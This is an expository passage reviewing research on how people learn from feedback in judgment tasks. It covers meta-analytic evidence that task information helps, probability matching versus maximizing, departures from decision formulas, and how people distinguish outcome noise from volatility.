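Karelaia and Hogarth's *Determinants of linear judgment* (2007) combined the results of 78 papers published over about five decades. The papers covered 259 task environments, each a particular task or experimental setting, with an average of 19 people making 88 judgments each. The journal version (2008) covers 249 environments from 86 papers. Both versions conclude that task information is the most effective form of feedback. The figures that follow are from the 2007 version.

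Karelaia and Hogarth use "cognitive feedback" only for information about how a person makes judgments, which is one of the three parts of cognitive feedback in Balzer's definition, and they treat task information as a separate category. Their finding that "neither outcome nor cognitive feedback helps to learn" therefore doesn't contradict the finding that cognitive feedback in the broader sense improves judgment.

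The researchers compared tasks with different amounts of noise using linear cognitive ability, the part of the lens model equation that depends on the person. It equals G × Rₛ, or knowledge times consistency. If C is 0, someone with an achievement of 0.60 on a task with a predictability of 0.80 has a linear cognitive ability of 0.60 / 0.80 = 0.75.

In environments where people had several blocks of trials to learn, Karelaia and Hogarth compared the first block with the last. Average ability rose by 0.20, and the gains varied with the type of feedback:

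| Feedback | Ability at the start | Average gain | Environments with a measured gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.49 | 0.28 | 10 |
| Outcomes | 0.53 | 0.17 | 92 |
| Own way of judging | 0.48 | 0.25 | 25 |
| Task information | 0.35 | 0.35 | 19 |

These averages are poor evidence that task information works. People who received it gained the most, but they also started lowest. Adding their gain to their starting level gives about 0.70, while the groups without feedback ended at about 0.77. Some environments also appear in more than one row because people received more than one type of feedback.

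People who start with lower ability have more room to improve, and Karelaia and Hogarth estimated the size of this effect. Each 0.10 reduction in initial ability went with an extra gain of 0.03 to 0.06, depending on the statistical method. Groups with task information started 0.14 below groups without feedback, which would give them an extra gain of 0.04 to 0.08. The actual difference in gains was 0.07, so the different starting levels could explain all of it.

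The better evidence comes from regressions on 91 environments, which adjusted for initial ability and other differences such as the number of cues and trials and the participants' expertise. Task information added 0.08 to 0.12 to the gain in ability, which is modest compared with the average gain of 0.20 but large enough to matter. Neither outcome feedback nor information about a person's own judging had a detectable effect.

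There are two reasons for caution. First, task information had no significant effect in the regressions on achievement itself, which is what a forecaster or a physician would care about. At the average predictability of these tasks, an effect of 0.10 on ability would raise achievement by only about 0.08, and differences in predictability would make that increase harder to detect. Second, nobody randomly assigned feedback across the 91 environments, so researchers may have given task information more often in some kinds of task than in others. Balzer's experiments, which don't have this problem, also favor task information.

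Karelaia and Hogarth's data were too sparse for a full analysis, but their preliminary analysis also suggested that task information was more likely to help when the cues overlapped. Schmitt, Coyle and Saari's experiment would lead one to expect the opposite, and the question seems open.

### Do people learn less when outcomes are noisier?

In the meta-analysis, linear cognitive ability had a correlation of only 0.06 with predictability across all the environments. Knowledge and consistency, taken separately, were also nearly unrelated to predictability. These results are some evidence against the idea that noise itself prevents people from learning.

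Average ability was 0.66, so people typically reached about two-thirds of the best possible correlation, and this fraction was about the same in noisy and predictable tasks. Brehmer reported in 1976 that people are less consistent in less predictable tasks, which would mean they come closer to the best possible correlation in predictable ones. In the meta-analysis, consistency was no higher in the more predictable tasks, although average consistency (0.80) and average predictability (0.79) were almost equal.

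Adding noise to a task may still be harmful, because the environments differed in many other ways and the noisy ones may have been easier in some respects. In two experiments with 48 undergraduates, published in 1978, Brehmer found that people's judgments were more consistent on more predictable tasks. To check that this wasn't a quirk of the lens model, he compared the usual measure of consistency with how closely people repeated their own earlier judgments, and the two measures agreed closely.

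Field results are in the same direction as those of Brehmer's experiments. In the 45 field environments with the necessary data, predictability correlated 0.52 with consistency and 0.35 with ability. The near-zero overall figure comes mainly from laboratory environments, which made up about four-fifths of the total. Noise probably makes people somewhat less consistent, other things being equal, but it is not the main reason people learn some tasks well and others badly.

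### An exception with yes-or-no cues

Castellan's experiment looks like a serious exception, because no message raised the share of correct predictions, even though some messages contained task information and students had plenty of room to improve. In one of the two tasks, one feature of the figure was useless, and anyone who always followed the other would have been right 82% of the time. Students who saw only outcomes were right 61% of the time in the first 100 trials and 74% in the last 100. Groups that also saw the correct cue weights, whether or not they were shown their own weights, finished at between 70% and 75%.

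A later experiment by Castellan and Swaine (1977) had a similar result. Twenty-seven women worked on such a task for five days, and the strength of the cues changed from day to day. Different kinds of feedback led them to respond differently but had almost no effect on their overall accuracy.

In three experiments, Weston, Newell and colleagues (2009, *The effectiveness of feedback in multiple-cue probability learning*) showed that feedback could help with yes-or-no cues if it helped people infer a cue's polarity, meaning which outcome each value of the cue favors. People seemed to use this information to add up the evidence from the cues, even though the task didn't follow an additive rule.

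Castellan's messages gave the size of each weight but not its direction. A student who saw a weight of 0.64 for the orientation of the bars would know that the bars mattered, but not whether vertical bars favored the left arrow or the right. This matters less with numerical cues, because people tend to assume, often correctly, that higher cue values go with higher outcomes. People have no such natural assumption about squares and triangles.

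This explains the early trials better than the late ones. In the first 100 trials of the task with the useless feature, students who saw only outcomes chose the likelier arrow about 69% of the time, so knowing the direction would have helped many of them. By the last 100 trials, they chose it about 88% of the time. Most had evidently worked out the direction by then, so a message stating it wouldn't obviously stop them from choosing the less likely arrow on the remaining trials.

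### Learning the task or receiving the answer

A fair objection to all of these comparisons is that task information may not help anyone learn. A person who is told that the correct weights are 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1 can calculate a good prediction without having learned anything from experience. If so, the experiments compare people who were given the rule with people who had to discover it.

Four single-cue experiments in Brehmer and Kuylenstierna (1978), *Task information and performance in probabilistic inference tasks*, support part of this objection. They tested information that describes the task but doesn't help people calculate a prediction. Telling people that the relationship between the cue and the outcome was probabilistic didn't lead them to adopt a statistical strategy, and telling them to use such a strategy didn't improve their performance.

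In an earlier experiment with 32 undergraduates, the same researchers told some participants how much error to expect even with the best strategy. Those participants did worse than the others, although the information might be expected to stop people from abandoning a good rule after every miss. Making the uncertainty seem natural didn't help either. In *Content and consistency in probabilistic inference tasks*, Brehmer and Kuylenstierna (1980) gave the task a subject that people regarded as uncertain, and the participants' general approach stayed the same.

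Similar instructions had helped in a task with several cues by improving the relative weights people gave them, which isn't possible with a single cue. People seem to benefit from learning which cues to use and how to use them, and much less from learning that they should expect to be wrong.

Even so, people don't always use the answer when they have it. Sniezek and Reeves (1986) had 64 undergraduates make 150 predictions from a single cue. Some also saw the average past outcome for the current cue value. Seeing the average greatly improved their accuracy. Repeating it would have been close to the best possible strategy, but they used it as a starting point and scattered their predictions around it.

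People may also disregard task information that conflicts with what they expect. In a 1977 dissertation that Holzworth summarizes, Adelman varied whether the wording of a task correctly suggested how the cues worked. When it did, people learned as well from outcomes as from cognitive feedback. When the wording was misleading, cognitive feedback was better than outcomes only when the experimenter took steps to ensure that people were highly motivated.

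Howson (1977), also in a dissertation, gave all participants complete instructions about a task before the trials began. Some then received noisy outcomes, some received calculated answers (apparently the values that the rule gives without random error), and some received no feedback. Those with noisy outcomes did worst and those with calculated answers did best. Even with these instructions, people who had worked without feedback performed worse when they started to receive noisy outcomes, although they believed they were improving.

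Testing whether task information teaches anything lasting requires taking it away and giving people a new task. Steinmann came close in 1974, following 16 undergraduates through eight tasks. People who had received information about both the task and their own judging later made better use of outcomes. Experience with earlier tasks also made them more accurate on later ones, because they became more consistent, not because they knew more about the new task. This suggests that people can learn to apply a rule consistently and carry that skill over to another task. However, only eight people received the combined information and four received outcomes alone, so the result needs a much larger replication.

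## Binary choice experiments, where people abandon the better option

Inconsistency is easiest to see in a task with no cues. On each trial, a person predicts whether a green or a red light will come on. Green comes on 70% of the time, and the order is random, so earlier lights don't help predict the next one. The only useful thing to learn is that green is more common, and a person who knows this should predict green every time.

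Many people predict green on about 70% of the trials and red on the other 30%, roughly as often as each color appears, instead of always predicting green. Psychologists call this habit probability matching, and they call always predicting the likelier event maximizing. *Probability Matching, Fast and Slow* (Koehler and James, 2014) traces the finding to experiments published in 1951 and 1955.

Suppose green has probability p and a person predicts it on a share c of the trials. A prediction of green is right with probability p and a prediction of red with probability 1 − p, so

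Accuracy = pc + (1 − p)(1 − c)

When p is 0.7, someone who maximizes is right 70% of the time, while someone who matches is right only 0.7² + 0.3² = 0.49 + 0.09 = 58% of the time. Each prediction of red lowers the chance of being right from 70% to 30%, so a matcher who predicts red 30 times in 100 trials gets 30 × 0.4 = 12 fewer correct answers on average.

If people earn money for correct predictions, matching also violates stochastic dominance, a basic principle of rational choice. A higher chance of a prize is better than a lower chance of the same prize, whether a person likes or dislikes risk.

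In a 1969 experiment by Castellan, people bet repeatedly on which of two events would come next. Camerer and Hogarth (1999), in *The effects of financial incentives in experiments*, report how often they chose the likelier event on trials 81 to 180, when the stakes were about 4 cents or 40 cents a trial in 1997 prices. The formula above gives the accuracy to expect from those choices:

| Frequency of the likelier event | Stakes | How often people chose it | Expected accuracy | Best possible |
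| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 60% | 4 cents | 58% | 52% | 60% |
| 60% | 40 cents | 61% | 52% | 60% |
| 77.5% | 4 cents | 83% | 68% | 77.5% |
| 77.5% | 40 cents | 87% | 70% | 77.5% |

When one event occurred 60% of the time, people chose it almost exactly 60% of the time. When it occurred 77.5% of the time, they chose it somewhat more often than that, but their accuracy was still 7 to 9 points lower than always choosing it would have given. Raising the stakes tenfold recovered only about 2 of those points.

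### Overriding a rule that was right 70% of the time

People in these experiments had to find the better option themselves, but Arkes, Dawes and Christensen (1986) gave people a good rule at the start and tested whether they would keep to it. Participants saw the grades of 20 students and predicted which students had won honors. The rule was a simple formula that was right 70% of the time.

According to Holzworth, the researchers ran two experiments with 268 undergraduates. In the first, they warned some participants that abandoning the formula would probably make them do poorly. They told others that 70% was about as well as people could do, or encouraged them to beat it. The researchers also varied the pay. Some people earned cash for each correct judgment, some competed for a prize for the best judge in their group, and some had no financial incentive.

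People who received the warning did best, and so did people with no financial incentive. Those who heard that 70% was about the limit did as poorly as those encouraged to beat the formula. Camerer and Hogarth report that pay lowered accuracy, though the figures in their text and table differ slightly. In the text, accuracy was 66% for unpaid participants and 63% for those paid for each correct judgment. In the table, which refers to a control group, it was 70% for no pay, 64% for pay per judgment and 66% for the prize.

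The arithmetic is the same as for the lights. If people override the formula on a share d of the cases, and are no better than chance at spotting its mistakes, their accuracy is 0.7 − 0.4d. An accuracy of 66% then corresponds to overriding it for 2 of the 20 students, and 63% to overriding it for 3 or 4. A matcher would override it for 6. So people followed the formula for most students, but overriding it for just a few lowered their scores.

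Outcomes seem to have prompted many of these departures. The warning and the lack of pay led people to judge more consistently, while people in the other conditions changed strategy more often after a wrong judgment. The formula was bound to be wrong about 6 times in 20, so a single miss was no reason to drop it. People in the three-cue experiments similarly changed their weights after noisy trials. But the analysis compares people with different instructions and pay, so it doesn't show how well they would have done without seeing outcomes.

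The group competing in a 16-person contest may have had a good reason to depart from the formula. Everyone who follows it gets the same score. If the other 15 all follow it, a person who overrides it once has a 30% chance of beating them outright, while a person who also follows it has a one-in-16 chance of winning if the experimenter draws lots to settle the tie. Camerer and Hogarth note that such contests should encourage risk-taking in theory. The contest can't explain why people who earned money for each correct judgment also did worse, since they gained nothing by taking risks.

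In the second experiment, people who had expertise, or thought they did, used the rule less than others and did worse as a result. Overconfidence may also have discouraged people from using an equation in three later experiments, reported in *The Recalcitrance of Overconfidence and its Contribution to Decision Aid Neglect* (Sieck and Arkes, 2005). Participants judged from five cues whether a prospective juror favored physician-assisted suicide. They could look up the judgments of an equation that was right 77% of the time, but rarely did. They did worse than the equation and were highly overconfident.

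A 1990 experiment by Ashton suggests that pay hurts accuracy mainly when people already have a good rule. According to Camerer and Hogarth, people predicted company bond ratings, with prizes for the top performers in some groups. The prizes raised the average number of correct ratings from 4.64 to 5.58 among people without a decision aid, but lowered it from 6.38 to 6.04 among people with one. Prizes seem to have made both groups try harder, but people with the aid could do well with little effort, and the extra effort led them away from it.

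### Is matching a mistake?

The case that matching is an error rests mainly on experiments in which people know the odds and have no sequence to learn. In 2010, Koehler and James showed people ten pairs of cups, each with one green cup and one red. A dollar coin was under one cup in each pair. The experimenters had chosen each coin's cup by rolling a die with seven green faces and three red, and they told the participants so. People made all ten guesses before anyone turned over a cup, and they kept the coins they found. Choosing green every time would earn $7 on average, while matching would earn $5.80.

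The two most common responses were to choose green ten times and to choose it seven times. This also shows that individuals match, which a group average can't show. If 40% of people always chose green and the other 60% chose each color equally often, the group would choose green 70% of the time even though nobody matched.

Before the participants saw the results, the experimenters described the two strategies and asked which would earn more. Over 40% of those who had matched picked maximizing. In a second study, people who compared the strategies before guessing were more likely to maximize. For many people, matching is a mistake by their own standards, and they make it because the better strategy doesn't occur to them. Many other matchers didn't pick maximizing even when they saw both strategies, although Koehler and James suggest some may have been reluctant to admit a mistake.

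Rubinstein (2002) found something similar when students guessed the colors of cards in five sealed envelopes, making all five guesses at once. There were four possible colors, and green was the most likely. In two classes of 50 and 74 students, only 42% and 38% guessed green for every envelope. About 30% spread their guesses roughly in proportion to the odds.

Koehler and James think that people who hear about ten rolls of such a die automatically expect seven greens and three reds, and then match their predictions to that expectation instead of making the best guess on each roll. In *Banking on a Bad Bet* (2011), they tested this by making it harder to form an expectation about the whole series. In one experiment, people predicted the results of ten different games, such as drawing a ball from a bingo cage and spinning a wheel, instead of one game played ten times. Each game still had 70:30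 odds, but people matched less often.

The other reading is that matching is a by-product of a sensible search for patterns. Few sequences outside the laboratory are completely random, and someone who finds a pattern can do better than 70%. Suppose a person faces 1,000 trials and matches during the first 100 while looking for a pattern. If there isn't one, they will get 12 fewer answers right than if they had always chosen the better option. If they find one that always holds, they will be right on all 900 remaining trials instead of 70% of them, a gain of 270. The search is worthwhile if its chance of success is more than 12/270, or about 4%.

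*The smart potential behind probability matching* (Gaissmaier and Schooler, 2008) found evidence in two experiments that people may match because they are looking for patterns. Some of the people who matched when the sequence was random were more likely to find a pattern when one existed. Earlier researchers had also found that people maximize more when a second task occupies their verbal memory, presumably because they are less able to look for patterns. This suggests that matching isn't always a lazy shortcut, since distraction would then be unlikely to improve performance.

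Other matchers in Gaissmaier and Schooler's experiments seemed to use win-stay, lose-shift, repeating a prediction if it was right and switching if it was wrong. In one experiment, these matchers had low working memory capacity. With two possible events, following this strategy means always predicting whatever happened last. So if green comes on 70% of the time, the person predicts green 70% of the time, without knowing the odds or looking for a pattern.

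Peterson and Ulehla (1965) tested the pattern explanation by making patterns implausible. Holzworth reports that 21 people generated the random events by throwing a die, while another 21 saw a sequence the experimenters had arranged in advance. Those who threw the die chose the likelier event more often, and the difference was significant at the 0.01 level. Telling people that a task was probabilistic had little effect in Brehmer and Kuylenstierna's experiments, but people have less reason to suspect a pattern in their own throws. Throwing the die may also have drawn attention to the odds, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of making patterns implausible.

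One objection to the pattern explanation is that people can search for patterns without matching. They see which light comes on whatever they predict, so they could look for patterns while predicting green every time, without losing accuracy. Testing a pattern mentally may be harder than using it to make predictions, though. Searching is also worthwhile only if it eventually stops, and in two experiments that Alm and Brehmer reported in 1980, many of the 64 undergraduates never learned that a random task was random.

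Koehler and James replied to Gaissmaier and Schooler in *Probability matching in choice under uncertainty* (2009). They found that people betting for money kept matching even when they couldn't identify or exploit a pattern, and that many matchers rated maximizing as better once they saw it described. A search for patterns can't explain those results, or the guesses about cups and envelopes. But it still explains some of the matching well in tasks where people see one outcome at a time and don't know how the experimenter produced the sequence. Gaissmaier and Schooler conclude that both accounts are partly true.

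Camerer and Hogarth offer a third possibility, that people are bored. Making the same prediction hundreds of times is tedious, and winning a bet on the less likely color may be satisfying. At 4 cents for each correct prediction, 30 predictions of red in 100 trials would cost a matcher about 48 cents. Boredom is a much less plausible explanation for matching over ten cups.

### When outcomes do teach people to maximize

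People can quickly learn from outcomes which light is more common. If one light comes on 70% of the time, its expected lead over an even split reaches two standard errors after about 20 trials. A person who has to judge by results needs longer to learn that maximizing works better than matching. The accuracies differ by 0.12, and the standard error of the difference after n trials of each strategy is √((0.21 + 0.244)/n), or 0.67/√n. The person would therefore need about 125 trials of each strategy for the expected difference to reach two standard errors.

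In *A Re-Examination of Probability Matching and Rational Choice*, Shanks, Tunney and McCarthy (2002) gave people extensive training, large payments, and meaningful feedback at regular intervals. In each of three experiments, large proportions of the participants came to choose the better option every time, and all three factors contributed. Regular summaries could help by averaging out the luck in individual trials, which people otherwise have to do themselves.

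Shanks and colleagues regard their results as support for rational choice theory. The results do show that matching isn't a fixed limit on what people can learn from outcomes. But participants had unusually good conditions for learning, including a great many repetitions of the same choice. A physician or a manager seldom gets that many, so the results are weaker evidence about what people do outside the laboratory.

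Money also had a large effect in some of the early experiments. Camerer and Hogarth report that in Siegel, Siegel and Andrews (1964), people chose the likelier event 70% of the time without pay, 77% with pay and 93% at higher stakes. This increase was much larger than the 3 or 4 points in Castellan's experiment, although Castellan had no unpaid group. In *Learning From Feedback*, Hogarth, Gibbs and colleagues (1991) describe payments in such studies as moving people toward the best strategy but not all the way to it.

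Paying people improves their binary choices but made them worse at using the honors formula, because the two tasks reward different kinds of effort. Someone who watches the lights more closely can notice that predicting red is more likely to be wrong than right. The students' grades give people more to think about, so someone who wants to do better can always find a reason the formula might be wrong about a particular student.

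### How harshly the score punishes mistakes

Whether pay helps can also depend on how severely a score penalizes errors. Hogarth and colleagues tested this with numerical predictions. In their first experiment, 121 people saw the value of a variable on each trial and chose a number Q between 1 and 1,000. They then received a score:

Score = 500 − a(Q − D)²

Here D is the correct number, which depended on the variable participants saw and a small random amount. Participants knew they should try to get a high score, but not how the researchers calculated it. The constant a, which set the severity of the penalty, was 0.01, 0.05 or 0.5. A person who missed by 50 would score 475 with the lenient penalty, 375 with the intermediate one and −750 with the harsh one. About half of the participants earned one cent for each point of their average score above zero.

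The table shows how far people missed by on average, over two rounds of 30 trials:

| Penalty | Average miss without pay | Average miss with pay |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Lenient | 211 | 141 |
| Intermediate | 144 | 149 |
| Harsh | 181 | 199 |

Pay clearly helped under the lenient penalty. It seemed to hurt slightly under the harsh one, but that difference wasn't statistically significant on its own. The evidence is stronger that the effect of pay depended on the penalty (p = 0.02).

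In Hogarth and colleagues' explanation, a good score encourages people to keep and refine their strategy, a bad one encourages them to try something else, and money strengthens both reactions. In the second round, 68% of people with the lenient penalty averaged above zero, compared with only 5% of those with the harsh penalty. People with the harsh penalty were also less consistent.

A harsh penalty also makes scores depend more on luck. Based on Hogarth and colleagues' figures, the random part of D had a standard deviation of about 20. Someone who knew the correct rule would lose an average of 0.5 × 20² = 200 points per trial to chance under the harsh penalty, but only 4 under the lenient one. If the noise followed a bell curve, even that person would score below zero on about one trial in nine under the harsh penalty.

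Most of the participants' error did not come from noise. They missed by well over 100 on average, while someone using the correct rule would have missed by about 16. The experiment is therefore better evidence about how people react to bad scores than about how they handle randomness.

Too lenient a penalty also has a disadvantage, because a poor answer scores almost as well as a good one. In the second round, people with the intermediate penalty missed by 106 on average, compared with 150 for the lenient penalty and 161 for the harsh one. When the researchers tried to remove the harmful effects of bad scores in a later experiment, people performed better as the penalty became harsher. This suggests that harsh scores are informative if people don't keep changing strategy in response.

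## Tracking experiments, where people mistake noise for change

In most of the experiments described so far, the rule or the odds stayed the same, so changing strategy after a single miss was a mistake. But outside the laboratory, what people are trying to predict often changes. Pulcu and Browning (2025), in *Humans adapt rationally to approximate estimates of uncertainty*, give the example of a drive to work that takes longer than usual. The driver should use the same route tomorrow if the delay came from a broken-down lorry, but consider another if it came from new roadworks.

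The driver has to judge whether the delay came from outcome noise (random scatter around a stable underlying value, which some researchers call "stochasticity") or from volatility (real change in that value over time). Noise is a reason to react less to the latest outcome, and volatility is a reason to react more.

### How far to move after each error

Researchers usually describe learning in these tasks with a simple rule:

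New estimate = old estimate + a × (outcome − old estimate)

Here a is the learning rate. If a driver expects a journey to take 30 minutes and it takes 50, a learning rate of 0.1 raises the estimate to 32 minutes, and a learning rate of 1 raises it to 50.

Suppose the underlying value never changes and the outcomes scatter around it with variance s. Under this rule, the estimate becomes a weighted average of past outcomes. The latest outcome has a weight of a, the one before it a(1 − a), the one before that a(1 − a)², and so on. The variance of the estimate is s times the sum of the squared weights, which comes to s × a/(2 − a). The next outcome adds its own variance, s, so the variance of the prediction errors is

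s + s × a/(2 − a) = 2s/(2 − a)

A person who uses the last outcome as their next prediction (a = 1) has a prediction-error variance of 2s, twice the unavoidable minimum, because the noise in both outcomes adds to the error. With a learning rate of a = 0.1, the variance is about 5% above the minimum.

With a low learning rate, the estimate catches up slowly if the value does change. At 0.1, it takes about seven trials to make up half of a sudden jump. One solution is to start with a high rate and lower it, since a rate of 1/n on the nth outcome gives the plain average of all the outcomes so far. People seem to do something like this. According to a review by Bruckner, Heekeren and Nassar (2025), *Understanding learning through uncertainty and bias*, they tend to use higher learning rates when they are less certain of their estimates, as they are at the start of a task.

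### The best learning rate for a drifting value

If the value keeps drifting, the learning rate should never fall to zero. Suppose the value moves by a random amount with variance v before each trial, and each outcome contains noise with variance s. The Kalman filter, a standard method for tracking a moving quantity, then gives the best learning rate. *A model for learning based on the joint estimation of stochasticity* (Piray and Daw, 2021) uses this filter.

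Let P be the variance of the learner's error about the current value just before an outcome arrives. The best learning rate, K, is the share of the total uncertainty that comes from the learner's own ignorance:

K = P/(P + s)

The outcome reduces the learner's uncertainty to (1 − K)P, and the next drift adds v. Eventually these balance, so that P = (1 − K)P + v, which simplifies to KP = v. The first equation also gives P = Ks/(1 − K). Combining the two,

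K²s = v(1 − K)

With v = 1 and s = 9, this becomes 9K² + K − 1 = 0, so K is about 0.28. With v = 9 and s = 1, K is about 0.91.

Confusing the two situations is costly. For any learning rate a, the variance of the prediction errors is s + (a²s + v)/(a(2 − a)), which gives these results:

| Learning rate | Mostly noise (v = 1, s = 9) | Mostly change (v = 9, s = 1) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.28 | 12.5 | 19.7 |
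| 0.91 | 17.5 | 10.9 |

A learner can't tell from a single surprising outcome which situation they are in. With the right learning rate, errors have a standard deviation of 3.5 in the first situation and 3.3 in the second. If the errors follow a bell curve, an error of 5 is almost equally likely in both.

The order of the errors is more informative. If the value has moved and the estimate is lagging behind, the next error will probably be in the same direction. If the last outcome was noise and the person followed it, the next error will probably be in the opposite direction. At the best learning rate, successive errors have a correlation of zero. The correlation is about 0.67 for someone who uses a rate of 0.28 when 0.91 is best, and about −0.42 for someone who uses 0.91 when 0.28 is best.

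Piray and Daw describe the same clue in terms of outcomes. Noise and volatility both make outcomes more variable, but volatility raises the correlation between successive outcomes and noise lowers it. The learner needs many trials to use this clue, because two errors in a row often have the same sign by chance.

### A task where noise looked like change

Pulcu and Browning tested whether people could tell noise from volatility when both produced similar-looking outcomes. Seventy people chose repeatedly between two shapes, each of which brought a win and a loss of up to £1. They also saw what the other shape would have brought. They completed six blocks of 60 trials, the first for practice.

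The researchers varied noise and volatility separately. The average amount stayed constant in stable blocks, but in volatile blocks it jumped every 9 to 15 trials between a low range (25 to 40 pence) and a high one (60 to 75 pence). The noise had a standard deviation of either 5 or 35 pence. A typical jump was also about 35 pence, so in the noisier blocks an ordinary random deviation was about as large as a real change. Participants knew that the best option might change, but the researchers didn't tell them that noise and volatility varied.

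People correctly used higher learning rates in volatile blocks. They should also have used lower rates in noisy blocks, but noise had no significant overall effect on their learning rates (p = 0.43). In stable blocks, where there was no change to detect, more noise raised learning rates (p = 0.031). In volatile blocks, it seemed to lower them, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. A cruder measure, how much the previous outcome influenced the next choice, increased with noise overall (p = 0.03).

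The evidence that people failed to lower their learning rate when noise increased is stronger than the evidence that they raised it. Pulcu and Browning ran a program that estimated the current noise and volatility from the same outcomes, and its learning rate fell when noise increased (p < 0.001). The outcomes therefore contained the information people needed to lower theirs.

To find out what people were doing differently, the researchers damaged the program in several ways. When they removed its ability to follow changes in noise, its learning rate rose much more consistently with noise than people's did. When they removed its ability to follow changes in volatility, its learning rate fell in volatile blocks, whereas people's did not. The program matched people most closely when the researchers made its estimates coarser. The full program distinguished up to 20 levels of noise and volatility,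 while the coarsest version distinguished only "high" and "low". When the researchers fitted the coarseness to each person's choices, the program estimated noise more crudely than volatility and often classified noisy trials as volatile.

This coarse program also fitted people's choices better than two standard learning models. On a measure that penalizes extra parameters, where lower is better, it averaged 235. A model with constant learning rates scored 246, and one with separate learning rates for each block scored 281.

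Pulcu and Browning conclude that people respond sensibly to their own estimates but mistake noise for volatility. They acknowledge that the coarse program may match people's learning rates simply because they fitted it to the same choices, so they checked it against pupil size, which they had measured in 36 of the participants. They expected pupils to be larger when volatility was high and when noise was low. When they compared the actual blocks, volatility made no difference, and pupils were larger when noise was high. When they sorted the trials by the coarse program's estimates, both expected differences appeared.

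In a stricter test, the coarse program's noise estimates explained some of the variation in pupil size that the full program didn't (p = 0.04), but its volatility estimates did not (p = 0.75). A control program with a coarse estimate of the average amount explained nothing extra. This is independent but fairly weak support for the idea that people misjudge noise.

### Experiments in which people do separate the two

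In Piray and Daw's 2021 model, a learner estimates noise and volatility together. The learner tracks many candidate pairs of values, updates its prediction under each pair with the Kalman filter, and gives more weight to the pairs that best predict the outcomes. In simulations, the learning rate rose with volatility and fell with noise.

This model can attribute the same surprises to either noise or volatility, so damage to its estimate of one distorts its estimate of the other. A version that can't detect changes in noise attributes the extra scatter to volatility, so its learning rate rises when it should fall.

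Piray and Daw (2024), in *Computational processes of simultaneous learning of stochasticity and volatility in humans*, then tested people directly, with 223 participants in one online experiment and 420 in another. An invisible bird dropped bags of coins, and participants moved a bucket to catch them. The bird moved a little at random on every trial (volatility), and wind scattered the bags around it (noise). Each person completed four blocks of 50 trials, with different combinations of drift and wind. The formula above gives the best steady learning rate for each block:

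| | Less wind (s = 16) | More wind (s = 64) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Less drift (v = 4) | 0.39 | 0.22 |
| More drift (v = 49) | 0.79 | 0.57 |

In both experiments, people's average learning rate rose with volatility and fell with noise (p < 0.001 for each). But these changes were much smaller than ideal, and in the first experiment their learning rates were generally too high, especially when there was little drift.

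People also seemed to use the order of their errors. Their learning rate rose by about 0.03 after two errors in the same direction and fell by about as much after two in opposite directions. They took longer to respond when the product of the two errors was close to zero, which is when it is hardest to tell from the errors whether the cause was noise or change.

In the first experiment, almost 30% of people wrongly raised their learning rate when noise increased, and 35% wrongly lowered it when volatility increased. Piray and Daw describe these as distinct subgroups, but a single kind of learner could produce similar figures. The average effect of noise was about 0.43 times the standard deviation across individuals, so if the effects follow a bell curve, about a third of people would adjust in the wrong direction. Some of the variation must also be measurement error, since each block had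 only 50 trials. But some of the differences are real, because in the larger experiment people who adjusted in the wrong direction did worse at the task.

Even here, people may have confused noise with change to some extent. Piray and Daw fitted their model to the participants' responses, and its estimate of volatility rose somewhat when only the noise had increased. The disagreement with Pulcu and Browning is therefore partly about how much people confuse the two.

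### Why the results differ

Piray and Daw point out that Pulcu and Browning had a smaller sample. This could explain why Pulcu and Browning found no overall effect of noise, but it is a poor explanation for a significant increase during stable blocks. Piray and Daw also suggest that noise may work differently with binary observations. But participants in the published experiment saw amounts of money, and only their choices were binary.

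How the researchers measured learning may matter more. Piray and Daw could see how far each person moved the bucket after an error. Pulcu and Browning had to infer learning rates from choices, which also depend on how closely people follow their own estimates. Noise made people follow those estimates less closely, but it did not make them learn more slowly.

The instructions also differed. Piray and Daw explained that the bird and the wind were separate sources of randomness, let people practice, and gave them a comprehension quiz. This gave people some information about the task, although they still had to work out the amount of drift and wind for themselves. Pulcu and Browning's participants received much less information. Neither team varied the instructions, so their experiments can't show how much the extra information helped.

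Another difference is that the bird drifted, while the average amounts in Pulcu and Browning's task jumped. Foucault, Weber and Hunt, in *Environmental dynamics shape human learning*, compared the two kinds of change. People raised their learning rates sharply after large errors when the value could jump, but gave large and small errors more similar weight when it drifted. Someone who expects jumps may therefore learn faster in a noisy task, because noise produces more large errors. One of the journal's reviewers thought this might explain the conflicting results, but criticized the researchers for not fitting their models directly to people's responses.

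Jumps are easier to recognize when they are much larger than the noise. In earlier experiments by Nassar and colleagues, people did lower their learning rates when noise increased. The jumps in those experiments averaged 100 units, and the noise had a standard deviation of 5 or 10. When Pulcu and Browning ran their coarse program on those outcomes, its learning rate also fell with noise. An imperfect learner that responds incorrectly to noise in a hard task can therefore still respond correctly in an easier one.

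This makes it a little less likely that the people Brehmer described, who dropped a correct rule after a noisy miss, simply failed to understand chance. If rules sometimes change, a miss is a reason to consider a new one, and people may give the miss too much weight because they can't tell how noisy the task is.

### Are anxious people more likely to see change in noise?

Piray and Daw proposed in 2021 that anxiety mainly disrupts people's estimates of noise, which leads them to treat chance events as signs of change. If so, the more anxious people are, the more they should raise their learning rates when noise increases.

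McCoy and Lawson (2025) tested this in *The relationship between anxious traits and learning about changes in stochasticity*. Participants looked for a coin under one of two cups. The better cup hid the coin 75% of the time in less noisy blocks and 65% in noisier ones, and the other cup became the better one every 30 to 40 trials or every 15 to 20. Participants also filled out a questionnaire measuring how anxious they generally were.

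In the first experiment, with 80 people, noise made participants with higher anxiety more likely to switch cups after a loss (p = 0.021). This happened mainly when the cups swapped roles less often. The corresponding link between anxiety and learning rates was not statistically significant (p = 0.069).

McCoy and Lawson then preregistered a second experiment and analyzed data from 152 people. None of these associations appeared again (all p > 0.1). Instead, the more anxious half of the participants learned faster from wins when both noise and volatility were high. McCoy and Lawson see this as some support for Piray and Daw's theory, but the effect appeared in a different comparison from the one in the first experiment. The researchers compared many combinations of group, condition and learning rate, so they were likely to find some differences by chance. They point out that the first sample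 was younger, more anxious and mostly female, and that the second experiment used additional block orders.

Noise didn't lower learning rates in either experiment, even before the researchers took anxiety into account. In the first, noise raised the learning rate for wins when volatility was low. When volatility was high, noise made people's choices depend less on the values they had learned, much as in Pulcu and Browning's task. The two noise levels would have been hard to tell apart. Each block had 135 trials, but even someone who always knew which cup was better would need about 166 at each level for the expected difference between 75% and 65% to reach two standard errors.

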